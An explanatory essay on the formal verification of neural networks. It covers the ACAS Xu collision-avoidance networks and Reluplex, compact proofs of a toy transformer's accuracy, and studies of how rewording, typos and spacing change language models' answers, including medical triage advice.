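Almost none of the 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable on/off patterns of 300 units can occur. In a network with one input and one layer, each unit switches at a single point, so 300 units cut the line into at most 301 pieces. For one layer with many more units than inputs, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the number of regions as about mⁿ/n!, where m is the number of units and n the number of inputs. With 300 units and five inputs, this is 300⁵/120, or about 20 billion.

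Deeper networks can have far more regions, because a later unit's switching boundary can bend wherever it meets an earlier unit's boundary. But Hanin and Rolnick prove that networks with random weights have few regions on average, even when they are deep. Their upper bound on the number of regions in a given volume has the same form as the one-layer count, with m multiplied by a constant that depends on the steepness of the network's slopes and the variation in its thresholds. To create many more regions, units would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changed, which requires very steep or finely coordinated slopes. Random weights rarely produce either.

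The proof does not guarantee that the constant stays small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions while networks learned to classify handwritten digits. The number of regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space started near the predicted value and changed little. Twenty billion regions is therefore a reasonable estimate for one ACAS Xu network, though not a proven limit. That is smaller than the theoretical number of patterns by a factor of about 10⁸⁰, but a person reading one region per second would still need more than 600 years.

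A question about one kind of encounter involves fewer regions. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that passes a whole set of inputs through the network one unit at a time. Whenever a unit is active for some of the inputs and inactive for others, the program splits the set in two. For one question about a nearby intruder, it found 338,600 paths. The program checked four standard questions on all 45 networks, and each of the 180 checks took under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. A question about one network's entire input space was much harder, and the program went through hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

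In *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) start from the region around one input, identify the units that form its boundaries, and cross each boundary into the next region. In a network with two inputs and 20 units, they found 91 regions within the area of interest, out of about a million theoretically possible on/off patterns.

Enumeration is feasible here because the networks have few inputs. Bak and colleagues also tried it on image networks with hundreds of inputs, where it worked only for sufficiently small perturbations. They consider it the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths quickly becomes too large.

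### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, searches for an input within stated limits that produces a stated kind of output, such as a wrong advisory. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the network free of that fault within those limits. The obvious way to search is case splitting, which tries each ReLU as active and then as inactive. Each combination leaves a linear problem that the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can solve quickly, but n units can produce 2ⁿ such problems. Reluplex therefore puts off splitting for as long as it can, so it does not have to visit every region.

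Suppose we ask whether the score of the two-unit network can reach 9 when the intruder is between 2 and 6 km away. The search could go as follows:

- Work out bounds. At these distances, 10 − d is between 4 and 8, so the first unit is always active and needs no splitting. The second unit's input, 4 − d, is between −2 and 2, so that unit could be in either state.
- Ignore the second ReLU for now, and treat the unit's input and output as unrelated numbers. The simplex method might then propose a distance of 5 km and an output of 2, for a score of 5 + 2 × 2 = 9.
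- Repair the mistake. At 5 km the second unit's input is −1, so its output should be 0. Reluplex can change the input to 2 to match the output, which moves the intruder to 2 km. The first unit then gives 8, and the score is 8 + 2 × 2 = 12.

All the numbers are now consistent, so the answer is yes, with 2 km as an example. If we ask instead whether the score can exceed 12, the bounds show that it can't. The first unit gives at most 8 and the second at most 2, so no distance in the range can produce a score above 12, including distances nobody would think to test.

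Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, once it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others. Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered every question in 93 seconds or less, while the best general-purpose solver answered three.

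### Why some networks defeat the shortcuts

Katz and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, every method will be slow on some networks. Their proof translates a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A or B or not C", can hold at once.

In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. One ReLU can then check a condition with three parts q₁, q₂ and q₃:

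1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A program that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

The proof also has to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. The formula Katz and colleagues print for this purpose does not exclude them, but this is easy to fix by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to equal zero, which leaves only 0 and 1.

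### What the proofs established

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties that the networks ought to have. "No answer" means that Reluplex ran out of time.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | holds in 41, no answer in 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | fails in 35, holds in 1 |
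| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds in all |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | holds in all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
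| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | fails |
| 9. Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | holds |
| 10. Intruder far away, in another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | holds |

Bak and colleagues later found a violation of property 7, which concerns a whole input space. The failure of property 8 was useful to the engineers because Reluplex produced a specific input for which the network disagreed with the original table. They planned to correct this by retraining.

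A proof covers only the property as written. Property 3 concerns intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, so its proof does not cover an intruder at 1,900 feet. Bak and colleagues find property 1 strange because the system chooses an advisory by comparing scores, which makes the size of any one score irrelevant. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed. They monitored the rounding errors but could not rule them out, so their results fall slightly short of strict mathematical proof.

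### From one violation to a violation rate

Property 2 fails in most of the networks. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 they tested, while *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports them in 34 of all 45. These failures occur even though the property describes an intruder more than 10 miles away that is flying far more slowly than the drone. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the ones that fail are those that take over after the system has advised a turn. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than the engineers needed.

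A single counterexample also does not show how common violations are. Marzari and colleagues tried to measure the share of inputs within the property's range that violate it. Counting violations exactly is at least as hard as finding one, and their program for exact counting had not finished after 24 hours on any of the ACAS Xu networks they report.

The faster method samples some violations and divides the range so that about half of them lie on each side. It then keeps one side at random and repeats this until the remaining part is small enough to count the violations exactly. Doubling the count once for every division gives an estimate of the total, which the method lowers by about 1.4% so that it is slightly too low on average. A single estimate can still have up to a 98.6% chance of being too high. But the method keeps the lowest of 350 estimates, so its result is too high only if all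 350 are, which has a probability of at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8%.

For one network, this gave a violation rate of at least 2.35%, and a similar calculation for the safe inputs gave an upper limit of 5.22%. Both percentages count every input combination in the property's range equally. Real encounters are not spread evenly over that range, so the rate in actual flights could be much higher or lower.

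### Fragile advice and safe flights

Reluplex can also check whether a network is locally robust at an input, meaning that no change up to a chosen size alters the advisory. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs to one network. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 in each input value altered the advisory. At the other two, changes of up to 0.05 could alter it, but changes of up to 0.025 could not.

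Near a decision boundary, even a tiny input change may correctly switch the advisory. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore suggests limiting how much the scores may change, which makes sense at any input. Ideally the limit would hold for all inputs at once, but proving that requires comparing two copies of the network. This doubles the number of ReLUs, and Reluplex could complete the proof only for networks with a few dozen units.

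A sudden change in the advisory is dangerous only if following the advice leads to a collision. Irfan, Julian and colleagues therefore examined whole encounters in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They used ACAS sXu, a related system for small drones, and trained 50 networks with 150 ReLUs each. They first sampled regions where the table gives a single advisory and checked whether the networks did the same. In the median network, 99.66% of the sampled volume was robust, but in the worst only 67% was, and every network they tested had some adversarial examples.

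They then divided the possible positions and headings of the intruder into 34.6 million cells. For each cell, a verifier found every advisory the network could give there, and the program worked out which cells the intruder could be in one second later. It repeated this for the 100 seconds before the aircraft reached the same altitude. No sequence of advisories led to a collision, which they defined as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally at that moment. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,000 feet apart, compared with a guarantee of 781 feet for the original table. The drone receives new advice every second, which probably helps, because later advisories can make up for a bad one.

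The guarantee assumes that both aircraft fly at fixed speeds, the intruder never turns, and the drone turns at exactly the advised rate. When Irfan and colleagues allowed the turn rates to vary by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it was 475 feet, and they could no longer prove the system safe. The networks may still be safe in that case, since the method overestimates the range of positions the aircraft can reach.

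### Verification in 2026

Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks to test new methods. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask how likely a network is to give a safe output when its sensor readings are noisy. Their program fits a tree to sampled inputs and uses it to divide the input space into boxes, not to explain the network. It then tries to prove that each box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and divides the undecided boxes again.

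On nine ACAS Xu networks, the program narrowed the probability of a safe output to a range 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide. This took less than seven minutes per network, while a simpler method that always halves the longest side of a box had not finished any of them after two hours. The results were weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs, where the ranges were 8 to 65 points wide. The amount of computation can still grow steeply with the number of inputs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and an image classifier has far more than nine.

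### Why did it turn left?

Suppose a drone receives the advisory "strong left" in an encounter covered by property 9, and its operator asks why. Xu and colleagues argue that visiting every region fully describes a network's behaviour and makes the network easier to interpret. For property 9, that means 338,600 regions with 30 numbers each, or about 10 million numbers. The operator could look up the region that contains this encounter and see exactly how its formulas produce the five scores. But those formulas may not hold for a slightly different encounter, and the weights do not show why the network should have them. A proof can answer a question and still contain little that a person can reuse, and some researchers now use the length of a proof as a measure of understanding.

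The property that Reluplex proved is more helpful than the proof. Property 9 concerns an intruder between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away, 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the drone's nose, flying slowly in almost the opposite direction. If the previous advisory was "weak right", the network that Reluplex checked always responds to such an intruder with "strong left". The property is much like a sufficient reason because it gives conditions that guarantee the advisory. It is also easy to see why the drone should turn away from an aircraft on its right. However, someone had to think of the property before Reluplex could check it.

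The same tools can answer other questions about a single encounter. Xu and colleagues show how to search outwards from an input, region by region, for the nearest input that gets a different output. This yields a counterfactual explanation, such as how much further left the intruder would have had to be for the advice to change.

The reason for the advice is in the calculation behind the original table, where engineers weighed collisions against unnecessary alerts, and not in any of these answers. The network learned to copy the results of that calculation without the reasoning behind them, much as MYCIN contained the age limit for tetracycline but not the reason for it, which was the drug's effect on children's teeth. To judge whether turning left is good advice, an engineer has to go back to the model of encounters used to produce the table.

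## A toy transformer: measuring how much understanding a list of cases contains

A program can check every path through a collision-avoidance network without helping an engineer understand why the drone turns left. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this missing understanding. They chose a task small enough to test on every input, wrote long and short proofs of a network's accuracy, and compared how much each proof relied on knowing how the network works.

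The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running the network on all of them takes a minute or two. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of the same design with different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the inputs. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

### Three routes to an answer

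The networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models, cut down to one layer without ReLU units. Each network gives points to all 64 possible answers and outputs the one with the most. The points depend on three routes through the network:

- What to attend to: each of the four input numbers gets an attention score, which may also depend on the last number in the input. The network turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%.
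- What to copy: each input number adds points to the 64 answers, in proportion to its share of the attention.
- The direct path: the last number also adds some points of its own, regardless of the shares.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found a simple algorithm. Each step up in size multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, almost regardless of the last number. Copying then raises that number's own score more than any other number's. The direct path adds very little, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

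With the input 50, 12, 31, 20, the 50 gets nearly all the attention, and the network outputs 50. With 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention, so near-ties like this leave the least room for error. The task itself requires some sensitivity, since raising one of the 49s to 51 changes the right answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only 2,401 inputs contain no larger number.

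### One long proof and two short ones

Each proof has two parts: a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and a general argument that the network's true accuracy is never lower than this figure. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, not counting the time people spend finding the proof.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

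The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of values an input number can take, here 64. It uses the three routes to skip most inputs. If we ignore order, each input number pushes the network towards the right answer or a particular wrong one by an amount that is fixed for a given last number. The right answer beats the wrong one when these amounts add up to more than zero. Suppose that for the input 50, 12, 31, 20 the amounts are +100, −2, −5 and −1, for a total of 92. If we replace the 12 with a second 31, the total is 89, and if we replace the 31 with a second 12, it is 95. The original total lies between these two, so if the network gets both of those inputs right, it must also get the original right.

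The program therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations. It also calculates each route once and reuses the results, which reduces the work to about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million. Brute force could check only four inputs with that many operations. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31%. It doesn't count some inputs that the network gets right, because it assumes the least favourable order and because the network can be right about a mixed input even if it is wrong about one of the two simpler ones.

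Checking every combination of three numbers would take too many operations for the sub-cubic proof, so it groups together all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assumes that the input contains whichever of them would do the most harm. If the runner-up is too close to the largest number, the proof counts the model's answer as wrong. With a required gap of two, for example, it does this for every input where the runner-up is one below the largest, roughly 6% of inputs. This proof takes about 2²¹ operations, or 2 million, and guarantees an accuracy of about 70%.

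| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with a quicker estimate of what the pattern leaves out | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

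The last column counts the values someone would still have to look up one by one to know everything the network does, after accepting the proof's account of its structure. The brute-force proof gives no such account, so it leaves open how many points the network gives each of the 64 answers for each of the 16,777,216 inputs. That makes 2³⁰ values, or about a billion.

Someone who accepts the three routes needs only their tables. Attention, copying and the direct path each need a table of 64 by 64 values, and the small effects of position need two tables of 64 by 4. That makes 12,800 values, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

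Shorter proofs need more understanding because a program can safely skip an input only if some fact about the network, such as the way its three routes combine, guarantees that the network treats that input like one already checked. Without such a fact, checking half the inputs can certify an accuracy of at most 50%. Gross and colleagues also found that the parts of the proof they could not shorten matched the parts of the network they did not understand. They could not explain how the network's matrices (its tables of weights) combine to copy a number, so every proof had to work out the full copying table.

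The researchers compared 102 proof strategies and describe the link between proof length and understanding as suggestive. The link is weak among the shortest proofs, where one with 2¹² unexplained dimensions takes twice as many operations as one with 2¹³. The number of unexplained dimensions also depends on how the researchers divide the network into parts.

### Why the guarantee loosens

A short proof replaces part of the network with a simpler pattern and then has to put a limit on the error from whatever the pattern leaves out. In these networks, a single attention score for each number, whichever number comes last, accounts for nearly the whole attention table. The rest looks like noise. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this noise changes the difference between two numbers' attention scores by less than 1.85. Numbers one step apart in size have scores that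 differ by about 7, so the noise has little effect.

Four matrices multiplied together produce the noise. Multiplying them out shows how small it is, but the shortest proofs cannot afford to do that. They have to work from the size of each matrix, and the resulting limits can be far too high:

- If the program multiplies the matrices first and then applies a general formula, the limit is 10.7, or about one and a half steps in size.
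- If it takes the strongest effect of each matrix and multiplies the four, the limit is 43, or about six steps.
- If it uses a measure of each matrix that is quicker to calculate, the limit is 2,732, or about 390 steps, although there are only 63 steps from 0 to 63.

The second and third limits allow for the noise from each matrix falling exactly where the next one magnifies it most. An attacker tries to create this kind of alignment when altering a photograph, but here the errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues found a better estimate, which gives a limit of 5.7. A quicker version gives 97, and using it lowers the average guarantee from 67.5% to 31.6%.

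Handling parts of the network separately causes a similar loss. Suppose one part adds 5 points when the last number is high and subtracts 5 when it is low, while another part does the opposite. The two always cancel, but a program that adds each part's worst case gets −10. Correcting for such mismatches raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview by Filan (2025), Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would have to describe how growth works and also show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. Gross says dealing with error terms takes up essentially the whole length of these proofs.

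A low guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but nobody can show with a short proof that the leftover errors cancel. The experiment gives some evidence that the quality of the explanation matters, because among networks with the same type of short proof, those whose attention came closest to the simple pattern tended to get higher guarantees.

### Explanation as compression

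Gross describes this kind of research as compressing explanations. The compression shortens the record of running the network on every input, rather than the description of the network. "It outputs the largest number" is a very short description, but it is false for about 0.08% of inputs and leaves out how the network finds the answer. A stand-in larger than the original network can still count as compression if only a small part of the stand-in runs on each input.

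By this standard, a full list of cases contains no understanding, however accurate it is. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier work on networks that add numbers as on a clock face, in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. The earlier researchers described one part of such a network by trying every input, so their description only copied that part's behaviour. A list of 16,777,216 correct answers likewise omits the fact that order hardly matters, although anyone patient enough could work it out from the list.

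Gross and colleagues chose a task that doesn't need a neural network, finding the largest of four numbers, because formal proofs take a lot of computation and they wanted to know whether any proof could beat brute force. The advantage over brute force grows with the size of the input. For networks that read 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

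Random sampling gives a better estimate of accuracy. Gross and colleagues used it to estimate that the 20-number networks are right about 99.5% of the time. But a sample can miss rare failures, and it does not test whether an explanation of the network is correct.

### A short proof that a person learns little from

Another objection is that proof length measures a computer's work, and a person may learn little from reading the proof. The cubic proof supports this objection. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed to get from brute force to the cubic proof is that the network finds the answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't need the fact that larger numbers get more attention, which is the core of the algorithm. Only the shorter proofs that reduce attention to its main pattern use that fact, and even those don't use the finding that attention rises almost steadily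 with size.

Gross and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had already found the algorithm with ordinary methods, such as plotting the tables and looking for patterns. The description "attend far more to larger numbers and copy what you attend to" is more useful to a reader than any of the 102 proof strategies, and it suggests where the network is likely to fail.

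The proofs are more valuable as a test of such explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses them to check the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other means. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses them to compare rival explanations of networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had missed and turned their own explanation into a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, although both had seemed plausible.

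### Larger networks

Adding ReLU units makes short proofs harder to find, because a program may have to check the combinations of units that can be on or off. Yip and colleagues avoided this problem for clock-face addition, where each unit acts like one thin box under a curve and the network adds up the boxes to approximate the area. The guarantees were still loose. Gross told Filan that this was because the researchers didn't understand why the errors of the individual boxes cancel as well as they do.

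Someone also had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general recipe that starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in every layer using one shared list of internal features. The recipe gave informative limits within a single layer of a small language model that writes children's stories, but its guarantee for the whole model was worthless.

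One reason is that errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer. The limit on the error after each layer is the previous limit multiplied by the most that the layer can magnify a change, plus any error the layer adds. If each of 12 layers could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the final limit would be about 41. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a similar calculation for language models with up to 3 billion parameters.

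Pessimism is only one cause of the poor guarantees. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated how far simplified stand-ins for the layers of GPT-2, an early language model, could differ from the originals when the input changed slightly. The calculated limits grew in the later layers, but so did the actual errors they found by searching for bad inputs, so those stand-ins really were less accurate.

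Gross told Filan in 2025 that he did not expect short proofs about ordinary deployed models, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that such methods still work only on small models. Gross saw more hope for high-stakes systems whose developers are willing to retrain the model until it fits an explanation they can prove. In related work, Ladner and Althoff retrained the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer to make it easier to verify, which cut the upper bound on its error by about 90%.

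## Language models: different answers to the same question in other words

The toy transformer had only about 17 million possible inputs, but a chatbot receives whatever people type, and people describe the same thing with different spelling, punctuation and tone. A language model may give two patients with the same rash different advice because one of them typed an extra space.

### How an extra space changes the answer

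Before a language model processes a message, a program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a long list of numbers. "Headache" might be a single token, while the misspelling "headahce" might become the three tokens "head", "ah" and "ce". An extra space can also add a token, which shifts every later token by one position. Unlike a pixel, whose brightness can change by one step, a token can only be swapped for a different one. An edit that a reader barely notices can therefore give the network quite different numbers.

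The model then computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it has written "You" in reply to a message about a rash, and the only likely next tokens are "should", with a probability of 0.51, and "can", with 0.49. If the model always picks the most probable token, it writes "should". The score for "should" is only ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04 points, higher than the score for "can". If an extra space in the message shifts the difference by 0.08 points in favor of "can", the probabilities reverse and the model writes "can".

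The chosen token then becomes part of the input for every later step. The most probable continuation might be "see a doctor this week" after "You should", but "treat this at home with a mild cream" after "You can". Each answer builds on its opening, so the two become more different as they go on, even though the messages differed by only one space.

Many near-ties between candidate tokens are harmless because both candidates lead to the same advice in different words. Long answers contain many near-ties. If each of 300 tokens had a 1% chance of changing, only about 5% of answers would come out word for word the same.

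An answer with 20 near-ties along the way could take over a million different courses, as many as there are paths through a decision tree with 20 tests in a row. The possible inputs are even harder to list. A 30-word message has 29 gaps between words, and if each gap can hold one or two spaces, the message has more than 500 million versions that a reader would call identical.

### Chance and rounding

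When a chatbot draws its tokens at random, as most do, the extra space only lowers the chance of "should" from 51% to 49%, which no patient would notice. But the random draw often changes the advice even when the message stays the same. Two answers to the original message would begin differently 49.98% of the time, compared with 50.02% for one answer to the original and one to the edited message. An experimenter who sent each version once might conclude that the space changes half of all advice, when it raises the rate of different openings by only 0.04 percentage points.

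Rounding can also decide a near-tie, so even two runs on the same hardware can give different outputs. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 gives 1.00 from left to right, but 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

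Both effects largely average out over a whole exam. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports that total accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points when each combination of model and prompt was run five times on the same questions. If a model's score changes on a reworded exam, the wording is the likely cause only if the change is larger than that.

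### How much depended on the scoring

Early tests found far larger changes. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of prompts, including capitalization, colons, spacing and option numbering. For each of 53 tasks, they compared ten layouts and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst. The median gap was 7.5 points, and on one task LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, had a gap of 76 points. No layout was best for every model. When one of two LLaMA-2 models beat the other by at least two points under one layout, it lost by at least two points under another about 14% of the time.

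For their main results, Sclar and colleagues checked whether the right option had a higher probability than the other valid options, not what the models wrote. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring creates much of the apparent sensitivity. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give every bare letter a low probability, and the ranking of those letters may then be weak evidence of which option it would have chosen.

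One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates, always taking the most probable token. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates when its answers were scored by the probability it gave each option, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full answers and judged them, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

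This is a strong objection to the early figures, but it concerns a model's average score. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, with every question asked under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers got the same verdict, which Hua and colleagues present as high agreement. For the rest, about one question in four, the choice of template could decide whether the answer was right. On a set of very hard science questions, the share was nearly one in two.

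An average score can hide changes in individual answers because they cancel out. If a new wording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same, but twenty people get a different answer.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models with random sampling turned off. They had a language model reword factual and mathematical questions and discarded versions that failed two checks for a change of meaning. On short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when scored by the majority verdict across all wordings. But for 29.7% of the questions, the verdict (right, wrong or not attempted) differed between wordings. On school mathematics, it differed for 15%. Larger models and models that wrote out long reasoning first were generally more consistent across wordings.

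Some of these conflicts may come from rewordings that changed the meaning, since people who checked about 1,250 pairs disagreed with the filter in 2% to 8% of cases. Those cases are too few to explain most of the conflicts in the weaker models, which gave conflicting verdicts on up to 47% of questions. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about tissue slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of their answers.

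Faghih and colleagues also tried a remedy in which the model rewords the question several times before answering. The share of right answers rose for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5 it rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but the share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. Only GPT-4.1 gained right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

### The same patient in different words

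A changed answer matters more when somebody might act on it. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, altered patients' messages in ways that should make no medical difference. They used 61 cancer cases, each with a summary written by GPT-4 and a patient's question, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They left out conditions for which the patient's gender matters.

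Each message got nine edits. Simple programs made five of them: typing errors in 3% of the characters, extra spaces or line breaks, all capitals, all lower case, and exclamation marks instead of full stops. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound unsure, or made the language more colourful. One patient with skin cancer asked whether a new rash was a side effect of treatment. The unsure version added "I think" and "perhaps", and the colourful one began with "Oh god".

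GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, each answered every version three times with random sampling. Llama-3-8B then extracted three decisions from the answers: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or referral. To allow for chance, Gourabathina and colleagues measured how often the decisions changed when the models answered the unaltered message again, and subtracted that rate.

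The table gives the results for the first decision, in percentage points above the rate for unaltered messages. The last column counts patients the model newly told to manage at home even though clinicians had judged they needed more care.

| Edit | Advice changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Unsure language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
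| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The other two decisions were steadier, with average increases of about 3 points. Overall accuracy did not change, but more of the mistakes now left patients with too little care.

Such errors would affect some patients more than others. Gourabathina and colleagues chose edits to imitate particular groups. They used typing errors and stray spaces for people with limited English or little experience of computers, and unsure language for people with health anxiety. Under most edits, the models' advice on seeing a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice on managing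 at home often changed more for men, but the models wrongly told a larger share of women to look after themselves.

The gaps in care remained in messages without gender markers. The researchers asked each model to guess the gender of the patients in these messages, and found that recommended care differed between those it guessed were men and those it guessed were women. The guesses were right no more than 60% of the time, so these groups correspond only weakly to the patients' actual genders. One possible explanation is that the models associate some illnesses or degrees of urgency with one gender. GPT-4 never recommended urgent action for cancer patients it guessed were women.

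### How far the medical result can be trusted

Subtracting the rate for repeated messages accounts for random sampling, the main alternative explanation. But the same small model wrote four of the edits and read all the answers, although the researchers checked its work by hand. Some edits also seem to have changed more than they should. The published example of extra spaces has the stray word "male" in the middle of a sentence, and a woman's record with the gender removed still contains the line "Gender: male". If the models received texts like these, part of the effect came from garbled messages.

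An appendix gives results from runs without random sampling, which could have isolated the effect of the edits. But it lists a 24% change rate for unaltered messages, while that rate is assumed to be zero in the accompanying text, so the figures are hard to interpret.

A second experiment asked for a diagnosis in about 1,300 cases based on medical exam questions. The edits lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The average loss was 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and 7.5 points when the model read a description of the case. These figures don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

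The yes-or-no scoring may also have created some of the jumps. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that three fifths of models' prose answers to patients were conditional plans, and a third asked the patient a question. An answer such as "rest at home, but see a doctor if the rash spreads" has to be scored as yes or no, so a slight shift of emphasis could change the score.

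The largest gap in the 2025 study was that it didn't show how much doctors would change their advice in response to the same edits. To address this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, collected more than 7,000 judgements from ten physicians, none of whom saw two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, the doctors matched the majority judgement 90.5% of the time and GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, but GPT-4o's rate fell by 10 percentage points when the cases used colourful language.

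Because an edit might have accidentally changed something medically relevant, the researchers looked separately at the cases where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same after the edit. In those cases, the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the five models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points. Choosing cases this way makes the doctors look steadier than they are, because it leaves out every case where their majority advice changed, but it doesn't explain why the models became less accurate. MedGemma, the least accurate model before the edits, was also the most stable.

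In this study the models tended to recommend unnecessary care, especially after the edits, whereas in the 2025 study the edits led to too little care. The direction of the change seems to depend on the models and the cases. Gourabathina and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they wanted to show that the answers change, not that they change in a particular direction.

### Current models

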